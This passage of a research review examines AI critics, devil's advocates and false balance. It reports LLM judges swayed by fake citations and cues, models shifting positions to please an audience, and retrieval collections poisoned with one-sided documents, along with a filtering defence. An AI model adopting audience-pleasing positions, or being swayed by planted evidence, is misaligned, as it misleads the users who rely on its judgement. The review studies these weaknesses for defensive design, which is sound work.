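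Every model tested on the full set kept its answer on some issues despite one-sided arguments. The questions also had no correct answers, so changing sides wasn't necessarily a mistake.

When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When one supporting argument was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. This suggests that giving the critic some material from the other side along with the persuader's messages could be a simple protection. But it also means that one well-placed argument from a persuader can outweigh several others.

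More recent models also respond to one-sided arguments. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five open models short arguments on 30 political, historical and religious questions. When the largest, gpt-oss-120b, read the arguments as a single paragraph, its share of "yes" answers rose from 13% to 60%. Across the five models, though, most opinions remained negative or neutral. Arguments taken from a different question had less effect, so the content of the arguments mattered.

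A capable critic may still fail when an argument relies on bad evidence. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every language model tested as a judge, including a version of Claude Opus that reasoned before answering. The same judges were much better at noticing bad reasoning. When the researchers inserted a fallacy into the better of two answers, Opus correctly changed its verdict 93% of the time. A critic may have to look up the source to recognise a fake citation, whereas it can spot a fallacy by reading the text.

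A critic that checks the evidence can still give a verdict that contradicts its findings. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied AI judges that investigate before giving a verdict, and added cues that pointed towards a particular answer. In some cases the judge did much the same investigation as it had without the cue, reached the same conclusion, and then reversed its verdict to match the cue. Occasionally the cue helped by prompting a check that the judge had skipped without it. One possible safeguard is to run the critic first without the persuader's messages and then with them, and examine any case where the verdict changes.

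### Arguing against its own opinion

A critic may also argue less effectively for a position it doesn't hold. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. The paper treated an answer as a model's belief if the model still gave it when the question was reworded. All four models won more debates when they argued for their beliefs.

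If this result holds up, a critic that has the right answer will be less convincing when it rebuts true claims, which helps the user. But a critic that makes the same mistake as the persuader will produce a weaker case when told to object, just when the user needs a strong one.

But the judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tended to pick the same side of a question whichever debater argued for it. If it shared the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often on the side they believed even without arguing any better. GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing who had won, and generally rated those that went against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

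The models also tended to change sides to suit their audience. When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's belief, the model often chose to defend the position the judge would probably like. A critique assistant that knows its user's politics might likewise give her only the criticism she wants to hear.

### A critic that objects and then gives way

An AI that objects and then changes its mind may lead listeners to agree too. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader that ran on GPT-4.1. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as another listener and began by raising doubts. In two of these groups, Yuu announced in the third of five rounds that it agreed, while in the other it remained unconvinced.

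The table shows how much further people's attitudes moved towards healthy eating, on a five-point scale, than they did in the group where Yuu never gave way.

| Group | Extra change in attitude |
| --- | --- |
| Friendly chat with Yuu, which later gave way | +0.63 |
| Persuader alone | +0.36 |
| Yuu gave way, with no friendly chat beforehand | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Friendly chat with Yuu, which never gave way | 0 |

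People's acceptance of the persuader's message rose sharply in the round when Yuu gave way. Until then it had been lower than in the persuader-only group, so some of the rise may only have undone the effect of Yuu's earlier doubts. Neither group in which Yuu gave way ended up significantly more persuaded than the persuader-only group. The study therefore doesn't show that adding a staged objector makes a persuader more effective.

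The clearer result is that when Yuu, the objector, never gave way, people became less receptive to the persuader's sound advice to eat regular, balanced meals. Every group that met an unconvinced Yuu had just had a friendly chat with it, so the study can't show how much of Yuu's influence came from familiarity. Friendliness that makes users listen to a critic's warnings could also make its false alarms more harmful.

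### Making the critic more independent

Using a critic from a different company than the persuader should help, but how much is uncertain. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, the effects of individual arguments had a median correlation of 0.72 between models from the same family and 0.51 between models from different families. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results had almost no correlation with those of the other models. A different provider doesn't guarantee different mistakes, so developers should measure how often a critic and a persuader make the same ones. Using a separate provider also makes it harder for one company to stage both sides of the conversation.

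A critic whose errors are independent of the persuader's can be more useful than a more accurate critic that shares the persuader's errors. Suppose the persuader is again wrong on 20 of 100 claims. A 90%-accurate critic that makes ten of the same errors catches the other ten and raises no false alarms. The 80%-accurate critic with independent errors catches 16 but also raises 16 false alarms. The less accurate critic may be the better choice if missed errors do serious harm and the user can check its objections.

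Two different models can make the same mistake if they rely on the same document. A critic should therefore search for its own evidence and open the persuader's citations, not just read the conversation. It probably shouldn't have access to the user's opinions unless it needs them to give advice.

The critic should also be free to agree. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* finds cases where an adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge, and proposes a cooperative version. But agreement is less informative when the critic tends to make the same mistakes as the persuader. In the earlier table, agreement cut the chance of an error from 20% to 6% when their mistakes were independent, and didn't reduce it at all when their mistakes were the same. A critic that agrees should therefore show what it checked, especially if it objected at first, so that the user can tell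 whether new evidence changed its verdict.

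## Does attaching a rebuttal to every claim mislead people about settled questions?

The simplest critique assistant would show a counterargument beside every claim a persuader makes, so its developers wouldn't have to decide which claims deserve one. But some of those claims are true and well established, and a reader who sees objections beside them may think experts disagree when they don't.

*False balance* means presenting two sides as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), it often comes from applying a sound journalistic principle, showing both sides, to the wrong questions. The principle suits matters of opinion, which have no objectively correct answer, but it misleads people about facts that anyone can check, such as whether Barack Obama was born in Hawaii.

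A journalist who wants to quote a critic of vaccines has to find one, and may notice how few experts qualify. A language model can write the criticism itself, as Claude did when it argued persuasively for wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' quiz. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that models write fluently enough to pass for human experts. It adds that their answers on technical subjects still usually reflect mainstream science, because mainstream science dominates the online material on those subjects.

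Developers remove that protection when they tell a model to rebut everything, because the model must then argue against mainstream science whenever the persuader's claim is consistent with the science. Since the model would object to any claim, its objection is no evidence that the claim is false.

### When readers already have the numbers

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether people can correct for false balance if they know exactly how many experts are on each side. In his last experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and saw how a panel of economists from leading universities had voted on it.

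| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Consumers benefit if taxis can charge more at busy times | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

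Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a short comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. For example, the opponent of the carbon tax wrote that no tax high enough to solve the problem was feasible worldwide. The labels made clear that Koehler had picked one comment from each side.

Participants then rated how much the panel agreed. They also estimated the chance that two randomly chosen panel members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement. The percentages contained everything they needed. For the carbon tax, the chance of two members sharing an opinion is

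0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87

and for the minimum wage it is about 0.35.

The comments made people see less agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the economists nearly all agreed, so these settled questions looked more like open ones. They had little effect on how much agreement people saw on the two divisive statements. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the settled questions to guide government policy.

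The effect was clearest when people rated agreement in general terms. It wasn't statistically significant for their predictions about 20 more economists. People may have taken in the numbers but still felt that the experts disagreed.

Koehler had found a similar pattern in three experiments on films. Participants saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews made it harder to tell good films from mediocre ones. The effect was small when people could skim the excerpts. In the first experiment, the average estimate for good films was 88.4 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them. The effect was larger when people had to rate each excerpt, and the averages were then 84.0 with the excerpts and 88.9 without them. A critique assistant that displays its rebuttals prominently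 may have a similar effect.

Koehler suggests that people may not allow for the dissenting comment having been chosen because it dissented. Two opposing comments may also make people picture two camps, which pulls their estimates towards the middle, or the conflict may make them feel less certain. He proposes testing whether it helps to show comments in proportion to the experts' views, or to tell readers that the journalist chose people who disagree. Telling readers looks more practical, since proportional coverage of the carbon tax would need about 46 supporting comments for each opposing one.

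### Do weight-of-evidence statements help?

A weight-of-evidence statement describes how much of the evidence or expert opinion supports each side. Physics Today's *New public editor at New York Times engages the false balance conundrum* quotes one from the newspaper's coverage of evolution: "There is no credible scientific challenge to the theory of evolution".

Imundo and Rapp (2022) tested these statements in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view made people think that fewer experts accepted climate change, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert, so readers may not discount an objection just because an AI wrote it. But the contrarian views had less influence on participants who read a statement emphasising the scientific consensus (Northwestern University, *False balance in news coverage of climate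 change*). Such a statement might help because people often lack the time or skills to evaluate the information themselves, as Rapp says in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*.

These findings are compatible with Koehler's. All his participants saw the experts' votes, so his experiments show that dissenting comments can distort people's impressions even when they have that information. Imundo and Rapp's experiments show that emphasising the consensus reduces the damage, but they don't show that doing so eliminates it. Koehler cites earlier studies that are consistent with this.

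The format may matter too. Koehler gave people a table of numbers, which may be less striking than a sentence stating what scientists agree on. He cites a study in which figures about vaccine safety worked better when shown beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested two ways to convey the weight of evidence without stating it. In three laboratory experiments, 887 people, nearly all students in Germany, watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. A science denier questioned the vaccine's safety and the health authorities' honesty, and people's intention to get vaccinated fell.

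Some participants saw five supporters of the vaccine and one denier, while others saw three of each. The five-to-one line-up gave no clear protection against the denier's message, even when every guest spoke. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, since about four in five participants could recall how many guests each side had.

Before the discussion, two of the experiments also showed some people a short text that explained false balance but didn't say whether this programme was an example of it. People who read the text lost less confidence in the vaccine and less of their intention to get it. The effect on general attitudes to the vaccine was clear in only one of the two experiments.

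| Study | How people learned about the weight of evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Koehler | Exact share of experts on each side | Dissenting comments still made experts seem more divided |
| Imundo and Rapp | Statement emphasising the consensus | Contrarian views carried less weight |
| Schmid and colleagues | More guests on the side with more evidence | No clear protection |
| Schmid and colleagues | General explanation of false balance beforehand | Smaller fall in confidence and vaccination intentions |

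The line-up may have failed because viewers had to work out what it meant. Five guests could reflect the state of the science or just the producer's choice. A critique assistant should therefore state the weight of evidence rather than hint at it, for example by listing more arguments on one side.

Schmid and colleagues also found that the denier did less harm when a supporter of the vaccine rebutted the denier's claims. The rebuttal reduced the harm more than the advance explanation did. An assistant that always rebuts would therefore work well against a persuader who denies a scientific consensus, but it causes false balance when the persuader is right.

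### Two-sided summaries written by AI

An AI system can present both sides from the start instead of rebutting a persuader. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers to questions on 20 disputed political issues, such as gun control and school vouchers. The questions came from Reddit posts.

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, then condensed the two into a balanced answer with one paragraph per side. Each participant rated four answers on different issues. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

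| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default answers, five models | 0.59–0.64 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Stray and colleagues define the most neutral answer using the two sides' approval scores, s₁ and s₂. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The most neutral of the remaining answers is the one with the smallest gap

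|s₁ − s₂|

The balanced answer did best by this measure on 60% of the issues, while no other type of answer did best on more than 15%. Each side also approved of the balanced answer only slightly less than of an answer that took their side.

Few readers complained of false balance. An AI model classified the comments of people who had strongly disliked an answer. Complaints that an answer treated unequal sides as equal appeared in 10% of these comments for balanced answers, 7% for one-sided answers and 6% for default answers. But people strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default ones, which works out at about four complaints of false balance per 1,000 ratings for both types.

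Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend partly on values. For instance, they asked whether people favoured carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. One of the people who disliked a balanced answer wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin", though whether the government should fund them also depends partly on values.

High approval doesn't show that two-sided summaries are safe for settled questions. Readers can recognise false balance only if they know which side the evidence supports. If the public is divided on a question scientists consider settled, an answer that gives each side a paragraph might win broad approval and still mislead people. Stray and colleagues suggest that their measure would encourage factual answers, because each side can penalise the other's errors, but they didn't test this on factual disputes.

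### Do models drift into false balance by themselves?

AI systems might also produce false balance without being told to, by softening their answers to please a sceptical user. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). The models answered questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution from users who expressed concern, mild doubt, strong doubt or no view.

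None of the models shifted to false balance. On climate change, Llama used almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen used somewhat more, with a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed. Users who were concerned rather than sceptical had almost no effect, so Llama and Qwen were responding to doubt. Because this measure counts certain kinds of phrases, Cheon also had an AI judge compare pairs of Llama's answers, and it rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs.

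The exceptions are worrying, though. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker when the user was sceptical, but its rebuttals of climate myths became stronger. When a user pressed doubts about climate change for five turns, Llama became less firm about basic facts but firmer in correcting myths. The conversation test used only a modest number of questions, and Cheon didn't test any of the strongest current models.

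Unlike these models, a critique assistant instructed to rebut every claim isn't free to defend the consensus, so its false balance is more likely to come from its instructions than from a tendency to please the user.

### Balancing the evidence a model reads

A two-sided answer may still be unfair if the model's sources mostly favour one side. Many AI systems search a collection of documents before answering, and someone could fill that collection with true but one-sided material. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against this on 210 controversial questions.

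Answers could score from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). When planted documents made up an average of 19% of the arguments available on a topic, Claude Opus 4.8's answers averaged +0.37 or −0.33, depending on which side the planted documents supported. Two people examined 252 of the planted documents and concluded that the claims in all of them were supported by their sources, so fact-checking wouldn't have stopped this.

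The defence uses a small model to label each document the search finds as for, against or neutral. It then passes the main model two documents from each side and one neutral document. Combined with an instruction to weigh both sides fairly, this selection brought both averages to about +0.02. The instruction alone left them at +0.26 and −0.29, so changing the evidence helped much more than telling the model to be fair.

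None of the questions in this test had a widely accepted answer. On a settled question, the same rule would create false balance. Suppose that 47 of the top 50 documents support a claim, two oppose it and one is neutral. If the filter doesn't find two opposing documents among the first 20, it searches as far as the fiftieth. The main model would then read two documents from each side, although supporting documents outnumber opposing ones by more than 20 to one.

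To solve this, the filter would need independent evidence about expert opinion, such as a survey of specialists or a systematic review of the research. Counting documents wouldn't work, because a real consensus and a large number of planted articles can look the same.

### The case for always showing the other side

If an assistant sometimes withholds rebuttals, someone has to decide which questions are settled, and a company or government could use that power to protect claims that suit it. An assistant that rebuts everything at least treats every speaker alike.

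Expert consensus has also been wrong. Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was a major cause. An assistant that hid objections to the medical consensus could have kept patients from hearing about the better explanation.

Even when the consensus is right, people may understand it better if they hear the strongest case against it. Stray and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's argument that people should engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". Koehler himself suggests that balanced journalism may matter more than ever now that people can choose news that confirms their views. Sceptics may also stop using an assistant that never takes their doubts seriously, and then it can't correct them.

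These are good reasons not to ban objections, but they don't show that every claim needs one. Marshall and Warren had specific evidence, so an assistant that raised only objections backed by evidence could still have reported their finding. An assistant that objected to everything would have shown it among thousands of unsupported objections, and patients would have had little reason to notice it. However, an assistant trained mainly on mainstream sources might have missed the finding, so requiring evidence can still favour the established view.

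### Four policies for the same two claims

Suppose one persuader says that human activity is causing global warming, a view Koehler notes is held by about 97% of climate scientists. Another says that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, a claim that divided the economists in his experiment. No experiment described here compared the four policies directly, but the evidence suggests what effect each might have.

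| Policy | Global warming | Minimum wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always rebut | The reader sees an objection and may think scientists are divided | The reader sees a serious opposing case |
| Rebut only when a flaw is found | Usually no objection, apart from false alarms | Possibly no objection, since the claim contains no obvious error |
| Rebut with a weight-of-evidence statement | The objection probably does less harm, but may still make scientists seem more divided | The reader sees the opposing case and learns that economists disagree |
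| Rebut on request | Only people who ask see an objection | People who don't ask hear one side |

Rebutting every claim works for the minimum wage but not for global warming. A critic that rebuts only when it finds a flaw would spare readers most needless objections on global warming, but it might have nothing to report if a persuader used accurate studies to make a one-sided case about the minimum wage.

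Offering rebuttals only on request gives users control, but they may not ask for them, just as few people clicked on outside links in the studies that Warren and colleagues cite. Someone the persuader has just convinced also has little reason to ask. On global warming, the people who ask for a rebuttal may mostly be sceptics already, so the assistant should also tell them which side most of the evidence supports.

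A combination of policies would probably work better than any single one. The assistant could report specific flaws in any claim, however widely accepted, and say how much of the evidence they affect. When it finds no flaw, it could add an opposing case only if there is evidence that experts are divided, and report how their views split. For the minimum wage, it might report that 38% of the panel agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain, then summarise the best evidence on each side. For global warming, it would give the consensus and include objections only if the user asks.

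The order may also matter. Koehler's participants were more likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy when they read the supporting economist's comment first (an average rating of 3.25 out of 5) than when they read the opponent's first (2.87). Where experts largely agree, the assistant should therefore put the majority's case before the objection.

Weight-of-evidence statements can also be wrong or vague. Physics Today reports that the New York Times had taken to writing that "mounting evidence" points to humans as a cause of climate change, which conveys much less agreement than 97%. An assistant writing its own statements could make the same mistake, or claim a consensus that doesn't exist. It should name and date the survey or review behind each statement. For the many questions with no such survey, it should describe the evidence it found without estimating how many experts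 agree.

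## Do language-model devil's advocates improve decisions?

Showing an objection to every claim can make experts seem more divided than they are. But groups can also agree too early, before anyone has looked for objections. One traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option the group favours, and a language model can now do this.

### What human devil's advocates achieve

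Research on people suggests that devil's advocates are useful. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* that earlier studies also found that groups performed better with devil's advocacy than with unchallenged expert advice.

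Real disagreement may work better than assigned disagreement. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated more thought than people playing devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people assigned to play devil's advocate may argue less persuasively than sincere dissenters because they don't believe what they are saying. They may also worry about being accepted by the group. A language model doesn't have that worry, and models can argue well for wrong answers. However, Carro and colleagues found that models won fewer debates when arguing against their own positions.

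Listeners may also take sincere dissent more seriously, because a colleague who risks an argument by disagreeing probably has a reason. If they know a machine was instructed to object, they can't make that inference, so any benefit has to come from the content of its objections.

### Opposing the machine or the majority

Chiang and colleagues tested AI devil's advocates in groups that already had advice from another AI. They recruited 350 people, who formed 120 groups of up to three, and asked each group to predict whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions, saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case and then voted.

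The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5 and came in four versions. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the one most group members had initially made. It either asked three short questions at the start or joined in throughout, replying to anyone who argued for the position it opposed.

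Of the four versions tested, only the one that opposed RiskComp and joined in throughout made groups more accurate by a statistically significant amount, and only barely (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly seven percentage points at most. With four versions, the chance that at least one would pass the significance threshold by luck could be as high as 19%.

It is also unclear whether this version reduced over-reliance, since none of the four versions clearly made groups less likely to accept RiskComp's wrong predictions. The gain in accuracy came mostly from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on, rather than from those it predicted least accurately. Chiang and colleagues think the devil's advocate might have helped more with those defendants if it had been given information about how RiskComp was trained.

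The versions that opposed the majority had no clear effect on accuracy or reliance. GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to persuade the majority. Chiang and colleagues also suggest that challenging people's own opinions may have lowered their confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive version opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp.

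RiskComp's predictions were worth challenging because only about 56% of them were right overall. If an objector opposed 100 of them, about 44 would be wrong. It would do more good than harm as long as groups rejected right predictions at less than 79% of the rate at which they rejected wrong ones (44/56). If RiskComp had been right 90% of the time, that threshold would have been 11% (10/90). A devil's advocate that always opposes a good adviser therefore helps only if the group is very good at recognising bad objections.

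The devil's advocates added little to people's perceived workload. But people who worked with the most successful version gave themselves the lowest performance ratings of any condition. They also found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than people in groups without a devil's advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant arguing caused some discomfort. If so, a company that chose a devil's advocate based on user satisfaction might reject the one that worked best.

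### Groups with a senior majority

Two South Korean studies tested whether an AI objector could help someone who is afraid to disagree with their superiors. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. Juniors also believed the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus.

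Each group did one task without AI and one with a GPT-4o devil's advocate that sent a counterargument after about every eight messages. With the AI, juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale, and seniors' rose from 5.72 to 6.19. Both were also more satisfied with the process. Juniors felt slightly safer expressing disagreement (psychological safety), and workload increased slightly, but both changes could be due to chance.

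*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* used the same tasks and roles with 96 people in 24 groups. Some groups had an AI that wrote its own counterarguments. In others, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and presented as its own opinions. Only the junior knew about this feature.

The table shows how juniors' ratings differed from those they gave without AI, on seven-point scales.

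| Juniors' rating | AI wrote its own counterarguments | AI also rephrased the junior's messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological safety | No clear change | −1.40 |
| Feeling marginalised | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | +1.17 | −0.63 |
| Overall experience of the process | +0.89 | −1.08 |
| Mental demand | No clear change | +0.81 |

Having the AI rephrase juniors' opinions was supposed to protect them, but it made them feel less safe and less satisfied, and interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". This didn't harm the junior when the AI had written the argument itself. But when the AI was passing on the junior's opinion, the seniors didn't know whose it was, and the junior watched them dismiss it. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, and then wait for its next turn.

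This fits the idea that listeners take dissent more seriously when they know someone believes it. The junior's dissent was sincere, but the seniors heard it from a machine. However, the researchers didn't compare the same message with and without a human name on it, so the rewording or the delay could also explain why it had so little influence.

Neither study measured decision quality. The tasks had no right answer, and participants only rated how good they thought the decision was. In the larger study, groups chose the seniors' preferred option 80% of the time. Juniors who felt better about a decision may therefore have gained little influence over it.

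The larger study probably isn't an independent replication either. With AI-written counterarguments, juniors' psychological safety averaged 4.08 (SD 2.15) in both studies, and some of the interview quotes are almost identical. The larger study may include the smaller one's groups.

### AI systems that run the discussion

An AI can also help a group by managing the discussion, without opposing anyone. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) with a *hidden-profile task*, in which each member knows different facts and the best option becomes clear only if they share them. They assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups and gave each group ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The facts each person received made Myloria look best, but the full set of 30 facts favoured Eldoron.

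In some groups, GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds, encouraged quiet members to speak, and tracked each city's pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a one-time reminder to share information, or no help.

| Help | Extra facts shared, compared with no help | Groups that chose Eldoron | Groups that would have chosen it by adding up the facts they shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
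| None | – | 31% | 60% |
| One-time reminder | 1.3 (not significant) | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 (not significant) | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o facilitator | 2.9 | 23% | 63% |

GPT-4o led groups to share more facts, but the differences in their final choices could easily be due to chance. Many groups had enough information to choose Eldoron but didn't. They seemed to give too much weight to facts about Myloria, the city everyone had initially preferred. An objector that challenged the early favourite might help, whereas asking for more facts apparently doesn't.

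*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job, again with some information known to only one member. GPT-5 didn't know how good the candidates were, but it could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate by suggesting an alternative.

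After each new message, GPT-5 scored each kind of intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be, and acted only if the highest score was above 70. It scored the devil's advocate higher when people agreed quickly without discussing alternatives. In some groups each member got private messages, while in others everyone saw the same ones.

Both versions of the AI raised the share of correct decisions from 32.6% to 56.5%. This is the best evidence so far that an AI that sometimes objects can improve a group's decisions. But every group with AI could also get summaries and nudges, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed.

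Part of the improvement may also have come from getting people to agree. Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with AI had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. If two members had already found the best candidate and the AI helped them persuade the third, the group's decision would have become correct without anyone discovering new information. Groups whose members got private messages improved as much as the others, although they didn't clearly share more of the private information about the best candidate.

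The job candidates may also have been easier to compare than Alsobay and colleagues' cities. People knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so they could count those ratings, while choosing a city meant weighing different qualities, such as friendly residents against high humidity. The newer experiment also used smaller groups and a much stronger model. Any of these differences could explain why its facilitator succeeded.

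*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found no improvement in decisions in two studies with a total of 879 people. Groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, and their choices affected how the researchers donated $7,200. The first study compared facilitators that ran on three different models. The second compared having no facilitator with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one instructed mainly to summarise the discussion and the other to look for problems such as premature agreement.

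The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement within groups. There was no correct way to divide the money, so the studies can't show whether decisions got better or worse. People still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they found the discussion more inclusive, although participation didn't become more equal.

In an exploratory analysis that needs confirming, Parisi and colleagues found that the facilitators also changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. An AI without an assigned side might therefore still influence a decision. A devil's advocate that chooses when to object could do so by challenging only some early favourites. People might not notice, since participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators shifted the money.

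### People deciding alone

Schwenk's review suggests that a human devil's advocate can also help people who decide alone. Although they aren't under pressure to agree with colleagues, they may still stop looking after finding one plausible option.

Some AI experiments with individuals have tested gentler methods. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Chiang and colleagues, making people think harder about an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions. Both experiments measured how well people judged rather than how reflective they felt, but they used AI systems from before 2025, and neither method requires the AI to argue for the opposite conclusion.

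The debate experiments give newer but mixed evidence on full counterarguments. Seeing both sides helped Carro and colleagues' participants but did not clearly help Jain and colleagues' workers.

People who have to write the case against their own view can't skim it, but they can only use objections that occur to them. An AI critic could add the ones they miss. An experiment could compare people who write their own counterargument, people who read one from an AI, and people who write first and then read. The questions would need known answers, and many of the participants' first answers should be right, so that the experiment can also detect whether counterarguments lead people to abandon correct answers.

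### Will people keep listening?

People may eventually ignore a devil's advocate that always objects. Some of Chiang and colleagues' groups started ignoring one that repeated itself, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Lee and colleagues' system had a check against repetition, but a senior still said they increasingly felt they "kind of tended to ignore it" as the discussion went on.

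Inconsistency, like repetition, can lead people to stop listening. Seniors in the larger Korean study found the AI less credible because they noticed that it changed its position whenever the group's opinion changed. Any devil's advocate that always opposes the majority will have this problem. If a group moves from the safe candidate to the bold one, an AI that had been defending the bold candidate must start arguing against the same person.

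People who learn to ignore such an AI may miss an argument that matters. Córdova and colleagues' threshold might help because it lets the AI stay silent. But people may also agree quickly because the answer is obvious, so an AI that objects whenever they do will still raise false alarms. People might pay attention to it for longer if it also had to find a specific flaw before objecting.

None of these group experiments ran long enough to show whether people get used to an AI objector. The Korean groups used one for a single 20-minute task, and Chiang and colleagues' groups judged eight cases in one session. There were a few comments about losing interest, but these don't measure habituation. The novelty of the AI may also have made people pay more attention than they would at work.

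A better test would follow real teams for months. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) is a precedent, a longitudinal study of middle managers using human devil's advocacy. Some teams could have an AI that objects to every proposal, and others one that objects only when it finds a flaw. The researchers would occasionally plant a serious flaw in a proposal, and both AIs would point it out. If teams with the constant objector caught these flaws in the first week but missed them in the twelfth, while the other teams kept catching them, that would be clear evidence of habituation.

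## How well do AI-written notes work on social platforms?

On X (formerly Twitter), AI systems write context notes for public posts. Most readers see a note only after volunteers have approved it, whereas an AI devil's advocate presents its objections, good and bad, directly to the people making a decision. X publishes its notes and ratings, so researchers can study how well AI criticism works outside the laboratory.

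### How a note reaches readers

Suppose a post presents an old video of a flood as new. Users can request a note on it through Community Notes, X's programme for adding context to posts. A contributor drafts a note that gives the video's real date and links to a source. Other contributors rate the draft helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can say why, for example because it cites good sources or isn't needed. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score, and X displays the note under the post only if enough contributors with different points of view found it helpful.

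The scoring rule is a *bridging algorithm*, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its core, as Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, is a formula that predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, so it is positive when they match and negative when they clash. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings and uses i_n as the note's score.

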